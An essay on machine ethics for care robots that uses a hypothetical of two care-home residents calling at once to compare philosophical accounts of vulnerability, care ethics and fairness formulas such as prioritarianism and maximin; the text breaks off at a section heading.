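# Machine Ethics for Care Robots: Fairness Weighted by Vulnerability

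## What a care robot has to decide, and what machine ethics proposes

A care robot helps, monitors or keeps company with people who depend on others for care. Machine ethics studies whether and how to build moral decision-making into machines. A care robot that serves several people has to decide whom to help first. Even with one person, it sometimes has to choose between keeping them safe and doing as they ask. In both cases it may matter how vulnerable someone is, meaning how exposed they are to harm and how little they can do to protect themselves.

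Staff shortages drive much of the interest in care robots. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million by fiscal 2040, according to prefectural estimates in the health ministry briefing *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026).

### Care robots in late 2026

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, sorts the robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift. Socially assistive robots talk with residents, entertain them or connect them with other people.

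In Japan, care homes use sensors more than robots. The country's Care Work foundation surveyed 8,955 establishments in October 2025 and found that 66.7% of residential homes used a bed sensor every day, while 9.1% used a robotic aid for moving residents, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Across all kinds of care service, 1.0% used robots that converse with residents. Even so, the subsidy ceiling is higher for a machine that lifts or bathes people, at 1 million yen, than for other devices, at 300,000 yen. A bed sensor hardly fits Leineweber and colleagues' definition of a robot as a movable machine that acts with some autonomy, but it sets off alerts that a caregiver or a robot then has to answer.

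Figures for care robots as a whole are less reliable. In Fukuoka prefecture's late 2025 survey of care providers, *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, 18.6% of respondents had introduced care robots and another 8.9% had partly done so. Only 16.9% of providers replied, and those with robots may well have been more likely to respond.

Some European care homes use companion robots, though much of this use is still in trials. The Austrian magazine trend describes a test of 22 Lovots, small wheeled robots that hum and remember up to a hundred faces, in Danish and Swedish care facilities since August 2025. A Lovot cannot bring a glass of water, open a door or give anyone a pill. In a home in Albershausen, in south-west Germany, a robot named Emma recognises residents and recalls earlier conversations with them, according to bb.lv's *В доме престарелых завели робота* (2026), which draws on the Guardian.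 Euronews' *Cuando el cuidador es un robot* (2026) reports that some German homes now use such robots daily to chat with residents and remind them to take their medication. Other placements are short. Researchers brought the humanoid Ameca to a home in Leer for a study, where it led about two dozen residents through seated exercises, according to Volksstimme's *Fitness mit „Ameca“*. A Vienna nursing home used a Paro companion robot successfully but put it into storage when the project ended, trend reports.

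Delivery robots work mainly in hospitals. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics machines to carry specimens, medications and equipment, the trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. Care homes are further behind. In a trial at a Tokyo care home, the humanoid robot D1 understood spoken commands and handed over objects, but its arm shook and it spilled the liquid each time it tried to pour from a jug, according to 香港01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁 專家：距離實用仍遠*.

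Robots that lift a person without a caregiver's help are still prototypes. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had the Japanese humanoid AIREC move a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair, to their knowledge the first such transfer by a humanoid without human intervention. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the robot's joints limit it to about 35 kg, far less than most adults weigh. AIREC also replayed movements it had learned in simulation and did not correct them as it went. At a contest in a Beijing retirement community, a two-armed machine rated for 90 kg lifted a grown man from a care bed and set him down in a chair, but its maker told 北京日报 that the device is still a prototype (*人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”*, 2026). Washing is at a similar stage. Three Japanese companies planned to begin testing a machine that cleans the body with fine bubbles, without rubbing, at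 a group home for people with dementia in November 2026 (山田, *きょう介護の日、「人間洗濯機」で介護負担軽減へ*, 2026).

Shigeki Sugano, who leads the AIREC research, gave Reuters a reason for the lag, as reported in Magyar Hírlap's *Az AI által fejlesztett robotok kulcsfontosságúak lehetnek* (2025). He said that humanoids rarely come into direct contact with people, and that when they do, safety becomes an issue, as does matching the robot's movements to each person's. But even a robot without strong arms can face moral choices, such as which room to go to first or whether to call a nurse.

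### Mrs Vega and Mr Holt

Suppose a care home owns a single robot. It rolls along the corridors, carries small things, understands spoken requests and recognises the residents, but it cannot lift anyone. It can alert the night caregiver, who is busy with someone on another floor. Late in the evening two residents, Mrs Vega and Mr Holt, press their call buttons at the same time.

Mrs Vega is frail, her memory is failing, and she has fallen before. She wants to go to the bathroom, but her walking frame is out of reach. If nobody comes, she will probably try to walk there without it. She rarely calls for help because she hates to bother people, and she has asked the staff not to come every time she gets up at night.

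Mr Holt is clear-headed and steady on his feet, but his back hurts and he wants a bottle of water so he can take his painkiller. He could fetch it himself, slowly and in some pain. He calls often. Earlier in the evening he waited while the robot went to other people.

Both requests are plausible. Researchers at Kyung Hee University in Seoul asked 104 people aged 65 and over, all living in the community, what they would want from care robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that safety checks during bathroom use and bathing came first, at 32.7%, followed by help getting to the bathroom at night, at 30.8%. The respondents also had reservations that Mrs Vega might share, with 31.7% worried about a robot touching their body and 29.8% afraid that fewer people would visit them.

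The simplest program for the robot is a queue, which answers calls in the order they arrive and has no explicit moral rule. Because the calls here arrive together, the program also needs a tie-break. It could send the robot to the nearer room, the resident whose name comes first in the alphabet, or the one whose signal the network registered first. None of these criteria has anything to do with a walking frame or a painkiller. A coin toss would at least give both residents the same chance, but a programmer who chooses it for that reason has already made a judgement about fairness.

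The same problem arises without a tie. If Mr Holt had called a moment earlier, the queue would have sent the robot to him and left Mrs Vega to attempt the walk alone. The rule ranks calls by time and gives the danger of a fall no weight, which is itself a decision about how much that danger matters. The rule also favours residents who call promptly, because those who forget the button or hesitate to use it join the queue late or not at all.

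A queue still has advantages. Residents understand it, nobody can jump it by exaggerating their pain, and the robot needs no medical records to run it. But equal treatment and privacy are moral reasons, so a home that chooses the queue because of them takes a moral position, perhaps a defensible one. A home takes the same position without noticing if it chooses the queue because it was easy to program.

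If the robot went to Mrs Vega first, it would still have to decide whether to alert the caregiver. An alert would make Mrs Vega safer but go against what she has asked for.

### Machines that have moral effects and machines that weigh them

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn sets out the usual argument for machine ethics in care. Robots might let people stay in their own homes for longer, but only if no human has to supervise the robot all the time. An unsupervised robot will face morally significant situations, so it needs some capacity to deal with them. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, is thinking mainly of domestic care. The argument is weaker in a care home with staff on duty, where a machine can pass the decision to a nurse, but it still has some force there because when several alerts reach the nurse together, the system has to put one of them at the top of the screen.

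Misselhorn distinguishes three kinds of artificial moral agent. A *moral impact agent* has moral consequences that are not part of its design. The robot with the thoughtless queue is one, because it leaves Mrs Vega at risk, which nobody intended or guarded against. An *implicit moral agent* has a value built into its construction. An example is a robot with padded arms and motors too weak to bruise anyone, which is safer as a result but does not reason about safety. An *explicit moral agent* recognises morally relevant information, processes it and reaches a decision. Such a robot would represent the possible fall, the pain and the earlier wait, and use them to choose between Mrs Vega's room and Mr Holt's.

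Misselhorn compares the explicit agent to a chess program, which represents the positions of the pieces and picks a promising move. She also uses the comparison to answer the objection that the programmers make the moral decisions. Nobody writes out a chess program's every move in advance, she replies, and the designers of AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional human Go champion, could not have done so, because it plays far better than they do. This reply is convincing for systems of that complexity but weaker for a robot that runs on a handful of rules about who goes first, since a designer could list every case and see what the robot would do. Calling a care robot an explicit moral agent therefore does not settle how far it decides anything for itself, which depends on how it works.

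Even the most elaborate of these machines is, for Misselhorn, a moral agent only in a functional sense. It processes moral information and acts on the result, without consciousness, free will or responsibility. (Philosophers disagree about whether that deserves the name of moral agency at all.)

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

An explicit moral agent has to get its moral criteria from somewhere. In *top-down* design, the builders write in moral principles and the software applies them to the case at hand. Misselhorn gives the form of the inference, which for the care home might run as follows:

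- Principle: it is right to go first to the resident whom a delay would expose to the greater harm.
- Fact: a delay would expose Mrs Vega to the greater harm.
- Conclusion: it is right to go first to Mrs Vega.

The robot then goes. Misselhorn points out that a machine moves directly from conclusion to action because it has neither weakness of will nor interests of its own. The second line is the difficult one, because someone or something has to establish that a possible fall outweighs certain pain. They also have to decide how far ahead the robot should look, including whether a bad night for Mr Holt or his mood tomorrow should count.

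Jeremy, an early program that gives advice but does not act, leaves those estimates to its user. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen named it after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action and each person affected, the user enters a value from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant) and a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Jeremy then calculates which action has the best balance of pleasure over suffering. Its developers value its impartiality, which means that it gives Mrs Vega no extra weight for being frail. Her frailty can affect the result only if the user enters a worse or more likely outcome for her. Misselhorn worries that users may play down the harm to others when they themselves would benefit, which could happen if Mr Holt entered the values.

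One way to avoid choosing between users is to consider only one. Christopher Cloos's Utilibot project does this with a design for a household robot that protects and promotes one person's life, health and wellbeing. The robot starts with a medical questionnaire, monitors the user's pulse, blood pressure, ECG, temperature and blood oxygen, and learns over time how changes in the home affect them. It then selects the action likely to do the most good, such as making an emergency call when the readings suggest a stroke. This is a reasonable simplification for a person living alone, since family and friends can mostly look after themselves, but it doesn't cover two residents who both need care. Misselhorn suggests that this might be a reason to give every user their own robot. No robot would then have to choose between users, but many more robots would be needed, and the night caregiver would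 still have to decide which robot's alarm to answer first.

*Bottom-up* design has the machine learn from examples instead of written principles. The care home might record, over many nights, whom its experienced nurses went to first and what they knew about each resident at the time, and train a neural network on those records. The network would then choose between Mrs Vega and Mr Holt as the nurses chose in the most similar cases. The approach suits moral particularism, the philosophical view that good moral judgement doesn't consist in applying strict principles. Misselhorn doubts that it is suitable for care when used alone, because it is hard to tell when such a system has learned enough or how it will develop, and the people who depend on it bear the risk. She also thinks it important that people can see the moral basis of a decision, even when the decision is right. Another problem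 is that if the nurses tended to go first to whoever complained most, the network will learn to do the same.

A *hybrid* design fixes a framework of values in advance and lets the machine learn how to apply them. The builders might require the robot to consider safety, pain relief and the resident's own wishes, and forbid it ever to leave someone who is lying on the floor. Within those limits, it could learn that Mrs Vega minds a visit from the night staff much more than she minds the robot waiting outside the bathroom door. Misselhorn proposes a hybrid approach for care, though she holds that the best approach depends on where the machine will work and for what purpose. The drawback is that the framework limits what the robot can learn. If the builders leave out the time people have already spent waiting, the robot cannot learn from experience that Mr Holt has a grievance.

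### Fair choices and a notion of fairness

Whether the robot's choices are fair to Mrs Vega and Mr Holt is a separate question from whether the robot has any notion of fairness, though people tend to confuse the two. Customers at a bakery can argue about whether a ticket dispenser produces a fair order, say for a man who can barely stand, without supposing that the dispenser has a view. Conversely, a nurse with a fine sense of fairness may still go to the wrong room at the end of a double shift.

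The first question is about what happens to people, and humans have to set the standard. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, told *trend* that asking which values to build into a robot really means asking which values we want in the care of old people. Leineweber and colleagues found the argument that robots could avoid some of the bias in care because they behave the same way whatever a person's age, race or gender. They also found the complaint that robots cannot take account of how much older people's needs differ. A robot that treated Mrs Vega and Mr Holt exactly alike would satisfy the argument about bias but be open to the complaint about needs.

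The second question is about the robot itself, and seeing it go to the right room will not answer it. On Misselhorn's account, a functional moral agent follows the norms it has been given without reflecting on or challenging them. Mr Holt, by contrast, left waiting for the second time that evening, can ask whether the rule that sent the robot elsewhere is fair.

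## What vulnerability is and why it bears on fairness

A nurse who went to Mrs Vega before Mr Holt would probably explain that Mrs Vega is more vulnerable. One person can be more exposed to harm than another but better able to prevent it. Mr Holt's back already hurts, so the harm to him is certain, but he can do something about it. Mrs Vega may well reach the bathroom without falling, but if she loses her balance, she cannot stop herself from falling. Which of them is more vulnerable depends partly on how vulnerability is defined, and philosophers have given several accounts of it.

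### Being vulnerable to someone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin bases a general theory of responsibility on vulnerability in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He defines vulnerability as susceptibility to harm to one's interests, and holds that a person is always vulnerable to particular agents and threats. From this he derives a duty to protect those who are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, explain that the duty grows with the agent's power over the other person's interests and applies even if the agent never agreed to it. Parents must protect their children because the children depend on them, and Goodin thinks much the same is true of nurses and patients.

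Both residents depend on the care home, which owns the only robot and employs the only caregiver within reach. But the home's choice makes more difference to Mrs Vega, who cannot safely get to the bathroom alone, than to Mr Holt, who can fetch his own water. The robot should therefore go to her under Goodin's principle. However, how vulnerable someone is to an agent also depends on what that agent can do. If Mrs Vega were already on the floor, the robot could not lift her, and she would depend almost entirely on the caregiver. After sending the alert, the robot might do more good by taking Mr Holt his water, unless its company mattered to Mrs Vega while she waited.

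Goodin also holds that it makes no difference how a person became vulnerable. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes about dependency, disagrees, and Rogers and colleagues side with her. If a cleaner had moved Mrs Vega's walking frame, Goodin would say the home owes her exactly what it would if she had pushed the frame away herself. Most people would say it owes her more, and perhaps an apology. Similarly, if Mr Holt's back is worse tonight because the robot kept him waiting earlier, that history is relevant under Kittay's objection, but under Goodin's principle only what he needs now and who can provide it matter.

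### A condition everyone shares

In *The Vulnerable Subject*, the American legal theorist Martha Fineman (2008) describes vulnerability as a universal and constant part of the human condition. Everyone has a body that can fall ill, and everyone relies on other people and institutions. She criticizes the idea, common in liberal law and politics, that the typical citizen is an independent adult. She also objects to the phrase "vulnerable populations". According to Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) in *Vulnerability*, she objects because she thinks the phrase associates vulnerability with victimhood and pathology.

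On this account Mrs Vega, Mr Holt and the night caregiver are all vulnerable, so the definition doesn't determine which room the robot should visit first. Several bioethicists have raised the same objection to universal definitions in their field. If everyone who takes part in medical research is vulnerable, the word no longer helps an ethics committee find the people who need special protection.

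The objection is sound, but it partly misses Fineman's purpose, which is to examine the institutions through which a society manages its members' vulnerability. In the care home, her approach would lead us to examine the staffing plan and ask why one caregiver and one robot have to cover the whole building at night. A manager who took that question seriously might do more for both residents than a programmer who refined the robot's rule. But her approach does not help the robot tonight, when the staffing is already fixed.

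Fineman (2017) writes in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* that vulnerability manifests differently in individuals and often leaves them in very different positions. A universal condition can thus vary from person to person, much as everyone has a body temperature but only some people have a fever. Whether a robot can use these differences to decide where to go depends on what the differences are.

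### Sources and layers

Rogers and colleagues divide vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and it varies with age, health and disability. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flood may leave an insured family in a rich country vulnerable for a few weeks, but a family in a poor country with no help from the state may never recover. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive relationships and unjust institutions, and sometimes from well-meant help that makes things worse. The inherent and situational kinds can be *dispositional*, meaning the harm is only a possibility for now, or *occurrent*, meaning someone has to act at once to limit it.

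Mrs Vega's frailty and poor memory are inherent sources of vulnerability, and the distance to her walking frame is a situational one. She is always disposed to fall, but the vulnerability becomes occurrent when she needs the bathroom and nobody is there. Mr Holt's bad back is inherent, the missing bottle of water is situational, and his pain is occurrent. The home could easily create pathogenic vulnerability too. If the staff responded to Mrs Vega's falls by keeping her in bed, her legs would weaken and she would be more likely to fall. If the robot always left Mr Holt until last because he copes well, he might stop calling on the nights when he couldn't cope.

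The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna prefers to describe vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's context, rather than with labels such as "vulnerable group" that stay with people whatever their situation. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study about psychiatric inpatients and genetic research, explains that layers can overlap and that a person can acquire or lose them one at a time. It also warns that a fixed taxonomy can turn into a checklist, leading an ethics committee to overlook vulnerabilities that aren't listed. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells Luna's example of a woman who is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but becomes vulnerable in a country that restricts her reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and illiterate. According to *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, Luna and others call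 the condition that turns a layer into an actual vulnerability its trigger.

Mrs Vega has several layers of vulnerability: her unsteady legs, her memory, the frame out of reach, the late hour and her dislike of bothering people. Her need to go to the bathroom is the trigger. Mr Holt has fewer layers tonight. If his back seized up so badly tomorrow that he couldn't reach the call button, he might have more than she does, and a robot relying on a note in the files that marks her as the vulnerable one would then go to the wrong room. Thinking in layers also suggests a remedy that doesn't require ranking them. If someone put the frame beside Mrs Vega's bed and a bottle of water on Mr Holt's table before the night shift began, the robot might have no conflict to resolve.

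### Whether degrees of vulnerability can rank people

People are vulnerable to different degrees, and the degree changes with the situation. This partly answers the objection that vulnerability cannot rank people because everyone is vulnerable. The answer is incomplete, though, because someone still has to define what the degrees measure.

Rogers and colleagues, following the philosopher Soran Reader, suggest that a person's vulnerability depends on how many of their needs are occurrent and how much help it would take to meet them. By that measure Mrs Vega is probably more vulnerable than Mr Holt, since she needs far more help. But a resident with four small needs could also count as more vulnerable than a resident with one desperate need. Rogers and colleagues therefore give priority to vital needs, which a person cannot escape and which lead to serious harm or a stunted life if unmet. They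 add that which needs are vital depends partly on the person's circumstances, and they leave largely open how to rank those needs.

Even with a list of vital needs, the robot would have to compare unlike things. Mr Holt's pain is certain and moderate, while Mrs Vega's fall is uncertain but could be disastrous, and she is less able to protect herself. Someone could reasonably conclude that she comes first, but the concept of vulnerability doesn't determine how to weigh probability, severity and helplessness against each other, so any numerical formula needs those weights to be chosen separately.

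Philosophers also disagree about why vulnerability should count. Mackenzie and colleagues distinguish two views. Goodin and Kittay treat vulnerability itself as a source of obligation, while others treat it as a sign of moral claims that rest on something else, such as harm or need. Mackenzie and colleagues find the second view more plausible but don't argue for it in that work.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to give a robot a vulnerability weight, a number that makes a harm count for more when it happens to a more vulnerable person. Suppose the robot has already estimated how likely Mrs Vega is to fall and how badly a fall would injure her. If vulnerability only signals harm, that estimate already includes her frailty. Adding a weight would count her frailty twice, so the weight needs a separate justification.

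In public health ethics, the bioethicist Dan Brock argues for giving priority to people who are worse off, partly because the same resources improve their health by a larger proportion and partly because of justice. He thinks people made ill by poverty or homelessness have a stronger claim than people whose illness is nobody's fault, such as those with a genetic disease. Rogers and colleagues reply that it is hard to separate what people bring on themselves from what happens to them. The justice argument would also be awkward to apply in a care home, because the robot would need information about whether Mrs Vega grew frail through hardship or bad luck before it could decide whose call to answer.

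The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an official opinion on robots in nursing, notes that people who receive care are often in a weak position to express their needs and insist on them. This is a more practical reason for giving them extra weight. For Mrs Vega, for example, the weight could make up for the calls she doesn't make. It would then stand for needs that aren't reported to the robot and are therefore missing from its estimate of harm.

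Paul Formosa, a contributor to Mackenzie and colleagues' book, offers a way to reconcile such extra attention with equal treatment. Working from Kant's ethics, he argues that special vulnerability creates no new duties but makes existing ones more demanding. The home owes both Mrs Vega and Mr Holt help when they need it, but it has to do more to help her, such as looking in on her when she has not called.

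### Care ethics and its dispute with justice

Care ethicists approach the two residents differently. They reject the picture of morality as a set of universal rules that a detached judge applies to separate individuals, and they put attention to particular people and relationships in its place. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides the activity of care into phases, each of which calls for a moral quality of its own. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, summarise them. Applied to Mrs Vega, they might look like this:

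| Phase | Moral quality | At the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Someone notices that Mrs Vega is awake and may try to get up |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Someone accepts the task of dealing with it and works out what to do |
| Caregiving | Competence | The caregiver gets her to the bathroom without a fall |
| Receiving care | Responsiveness | Someone finds out how she took the help, and whether it embarrassed her |

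Tronto later added *caring with*, in which citizens of a democracy share the work of care and can trust one another to do it. A queue leaves out the first phase, noticing that someone needs care, so it fails residents who hesitate to call. It also leaves out checking whether the care helped, because it closes the call when the robot arrives.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls understood justice as fair terms of cooperation among citizens who can all contribute over a complete life. As Mackenzie and colleagues report, Kittay objects that some people cannot cooperate in this way, and that principles of justice have to apply to them too. Martha Nussbaum makes a similar objection on behalf of people with cognitive impairments, whom she thinks Rawls's assumptions effectively exclude from citizenship. If Mrs Vega's memory continues to fail, she will be able to return less and less of the help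 she receives, and a theory based on mutual advantage cannot easily explain why she is still owed that help.

Kittay proposes a wider kind of reciprocity, which she calls *doulia*. Looking after dependants makes people more vulnerable themselves, so society owes them support. This applies to the night caregiver. A robot that alerts her at every movement may make the residents safer but wear her out, and a calculation that covers only the residents leaves out her exhaustion.

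Attention to particular people also has a limit when two of them need help at once. A caregiver who listens carefully to Mr Holt will find his pain as real as Mrs Vega's danger. If she goes to the resident she is closer to, the other can fairly complain that she would not accept that reason if she were the one left waiting. This complaint is about impartiality, and is hard to state without something like a general principle. Tronto acknowledges that care involves conflict, and that resolving it takes more than telling people to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive.

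For this reason several philosophers have tried to combine the two approaches. Kittay herself treats the distribution of care as a matter of social justice. Sarah Clark Miller, whose work Mackenzie and colleagues discuss, derives a duty of care from Kantian premises. She argues that everyone has fundamental needs, including nutrition, health and bodily integrity, and that people whose needs go unmet lose some of their ability to act and choose. Others therefore have a duty to respond, and this duty covers all residents impartially. How they respond also matters, a concern that comes from care ethics. In the care home, Miller's account would put both calls ahead of a request to change the television channel. It would not clearly rank one call above the other, since Mrs Vega's safety and Mr Holt's pain both involve fundamental needs.

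### Designing a robot around care

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, has turned Tronto's ideas into a method for designing care robots. She adds criteria from care ethics to value-sensitive design, an approach in which designers take account of human values from the beginning. As Pirni and colleagues describe the method, designers should promote attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, the last of which includes the care receiver's ability to guide the caregiver.

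A design team could apply these values to the robot in the corridor. To make it attentive, they might have it detect when a resident is getting up, and to make it responsive, let Mrs Vega send it away. Van Wynsberghe also stresses how care distributes roles between people, so a team that followed her would have to consider how the caregiver's own attentiveness changes once a machine monitors residents. If she comes to rely on the robot, she may stop looking in on quiet residents like Mrs Vega, who were most likely to benefit.

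Pirni and colleagues share van Wynsberghe's distrust of fixed rules. They point out that a robot ordered to protect people might stop them from doing anything, because people who do nothing rarely get hurt. They also imagine a fire at the home of a patient who has guests. A robot that saves only its owner seems morally deficient, but people might be reluctant to buy one that treats everybody alike. No single formula balances the two interests.

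Pirni and colleagues object that a care-based method without principles gives a machine too little guidance. Human caregivers refine their judgement through empathy, which robots lack, and a robot that learns everything from experience will learn slowly and make many mistakes. They therefore add two principles, *autonomy* and *vulnerability*. They call these "orientative", borrowing from Kant's account of ideas that guide reason although nobody can fully experience what they describe. An orientative principle gives a direction but does not command a particular act. Neither principle takes priority over the other, even in extreme conflicts.

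They define both autonomy and vulnerability in terms of relationships. For them, autonomy means acting on principles that anyone else in the situation, including the person affected, could also endorse, rather than doing whatever one likes. Vulnerability is every human being's dependence on others. On these definitions, the principles of autonomy and vulnerability support each other, because people need one another to act freely at all.

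The proposal helps explain why a robot should not treat Mrs Vega's safety and her independence as simple opposites. It helps much less in deciding between her and Mr Holt. Pirni and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean the vulnerability of people who need help with daily activities, so their principle applies equally to both residents and has the same difficulty as Fineman's account. Because the proposal bans priorities between its two principles, it also gives the robot no answer when they conflict, as they may over the alert that Mrs Vega does not want. Pirni and colleagues present their work as a conceptual framework and leave others to translate it into engineering.

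They suggest that a robot could correct its mistakes by learning from people's approval and disapproval. But such a robot would probably learn to favour Mr Holt over Mrs Vega, who is more likely to apologise for calling, just as a network would if it were trained on nurses who went first to whoever complained most.

### Dignity, paternalism and stigma

Giving Mrs Vega more weight can also wrong her. Dignity is the worth that entitles a person to respect, and philosophers disagree about its basis. Nussbaum reads Kant as basing it on the capacities for moral reason and freedom, set apart from our animal nature. She holds that human dignity is the dignity of a needy, mortal animal whose rational powers grow and decline over a lifetime. On Nussbaum's view, Mrs Vega's failing memory does not reduce her dignity. That is harder to guarantee on the view she attributes to Kant, although Formosa argues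 that Kant's ethics takes human vulnerability seriously.

Either way, respect for Mrs Vega includes respect for her decisions. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and theories built on protection are prone to it. Rogers and colleagues make this criticism of Goodin, whose principle is to protect the vulnerable but offers little guidance when vulnerable people would rather take a risk. Rogers and colleagues argue that any response to vulnerability should aim to enable or restore the person's agency as far as possible. Miller calls such help *dignifying care*, in which the caregiver learns what the other person is trying to do and helps them do it.

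Mackenzie and colleagues make the related complaint that Fineman treats autonomy and vulnerability as opposites. Her position may be closer to theirs than this suggests. In *The Vulnerable Subject and the Responsive State*, she describes autonomy as something a society has to cultivate by attending to its members' needs. In the care home, that could mean a handrail and a well-placed walking frame, which would protect Mrs Vega and let her go to the bathroom without asking anybody.

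Dignity limits the weighting more in some decisions than in others. When the robot goes to Mrs Vega before Mr Holt, it doesn't override her wishes, since she called for help. Mr Holt might object, but on grounds of fairness. When the robot alerts the caregiver against Mrs Vega's wishes, her vulnerability becomes a reason to disregard them. A weight that is reasonable for ordering calls may therefore be quite wrong for deciding whether to overrule the caller. Failing memory complicates this, because she may not remember her last fall when she refuses help, but her view about who comes into her room at night may still be worth hearing.

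The kind of help matters too. In a survey that the German Ethics Council cites, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take their medication, but only half accepted one that helps them go to the toilet. The robot that makes Mrs Vega safer may also embarrass her, a problem that Mr Holt's bottle of water doesn't raise.

Labelling a group as vulnerable can harm it, even when the aim is to protect it. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American document on research ethics, singled out certain groups for special protection, among them the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers and colleagues describe how this approach can keep whole groups, including older people, out of studies, which leaves doctors with less evidence about how to treat them. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that the label can also stigmatise people with mental illness and lead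 to overprotection that leaves them less protected.

Age is an especially convenient label for a care robot because it is easy to look up. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* accepts that older people face a higher risk of illness on average, but argues that this does not show whether a particular person is vulnerable, since people age in very different ways. A rule that favoured the oldest resident might pass over a frail woman of seventy for a vigorous man of ninety. Dementia also carries a stigma, and Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, reports that people with the condition often suffer from this stigma before they have severe symptoms. If the robot visibly hurried to Mrs Vega every time, other residents might infer something about her mind that she had not chosen to share.

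Kropf (2025), in *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, considers it ethically problematic to call people vulnerable without letting them judge that for themselves. Always leaving the judgment to them would go too far, since people who underestimate a danger are often the most exposed to it, but the home can at least ask its residents. Mrs Vega might be glad to have the robot wait in the corridor while she walks to the bathroom, and agree that it should call the caregiver only if she falls or takes too long. She could decide this in the afternoon, when her walking frame is beside her and she has no urgent need to get up.

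## Formulas that give weight to the vulnerable

An agreement with Mrs Vega could settle what the robot does on evenings when only she needs it, but not what it does when Mr Holt calls at the same moment. The robot then has to compare what a visit would do for each of them, which means putting a number on each visit's effect.

Suppose wellbeing is measured on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Tonight Mrs Vega is at 2. If the robot pushes her walking frame within reach and accompanies her to the bathroom, she gains 3. Mr Holt is at 6, and his water and painkiller would raise him by 4. Whoever has to wait stays at the same level. These numbers only illustrate the formulas, and a real robot would have to estimate them and would sometimes get them wrong.

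### Four rules and a guarantee

Write u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ for the wellbeing of each of n residents once the robot has acted. Under the utilitarian rule of *greatest total benefit*, the robot chooses the action with the largest sum:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If the robot helps Mrs Vega, the two residents end up at 5 and 6, a total of 11. If it helps Mr Holt, they end up at 2 and 10, a total of 12, so the robot helps Mr Holt. The total doesn't depend on how wellbeing is spread. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that, by this rule, a population in which half the people have a wellbeing of 1 and the other half have 0 is just as good as one in which everybody has 0.5.

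A *vulnerability weight* multiplies a resident's gain. If b is the gain and v the weight, the robot chooses the action with the largest value of

v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₙbₙ

With a weight of 1.5 for Mrs Vega and 1 for Mr Holt, her gain counts as 4.5 and his as 4, so the robot goes to her.

*Prioritarianism* has no weights for particular people. It passes everybody's wellbeing through the same function g before adding up:

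g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function has to be strictly concave, meaning its curve flattens as it rises, so a gain counts for more the lower a person starts. Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, translate several theories of justice into rules for mobile robots and give the square root as an example of such a function. Helping Mrs Vega is then worth √5 − √2 = 0.822 and helping Mr Holt is worth √10 − √6 = 0.713, so the robot again goes to Mrs Vega.

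*Maximin*, which robotics researchers usually derive from Rawls, considers only the person who ends up worst off. The robot chooses the action with the largest value of

min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Under maximin, the robot helps Mrs Vega, because that leaves the worst-off resident at 5, while helping Mr Holt would leave Mrs Vega still at 2.

Three of the four rules agree, but their agreement depends on how much Mr Holt stands to gain. Suppose his pain is worse and relief would raise him by 5. His gain would then exceed Mrs Vega's weighted gain of 4.5. Under the square root, it would be worth √11 − √6 = 0.867, more than her 0.822. Under maximin, the robot would still go to her, however much he stood to gain.

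| Rule | Value of helping Mrs Vega | Value of helping Mr Holt | Who comes first | Mr Holt comes first if his gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 3 | 4 | Mr Holt | 3 |
| Vulnerability weight of 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | Mrs Vega | 4.5 |
| Square-root prioritarianism | 0.822 | 0.713 | Mrs Vega | about 4.7 |
| Maximin (level of the worst-off resident) | 5 | 2 | Mrs Vega | no gain is enough |

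The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) treats prioritarianism and maximin as a single principle. The last column shows why a care home should distinguish them. While Mrs Vega is the worst off, a maximin robot will not leave her waiting, but a prioritarian robot will if Mr Holt's need is great enough.

A *minimum service rate* does not rank the two calls at all. It limits what any of the four rules may do over time. If c is the number of visits a resident has received, the robot must keep

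cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ≥ φ

for every resident i, where φ is the guaranteed share. With two residents φ can be at most one half. Brandão and colleagues class such limits as sufficientarian, after the view that fairness means giving priority to people who fall below some threshold.

### Being vulnerable and being badly off

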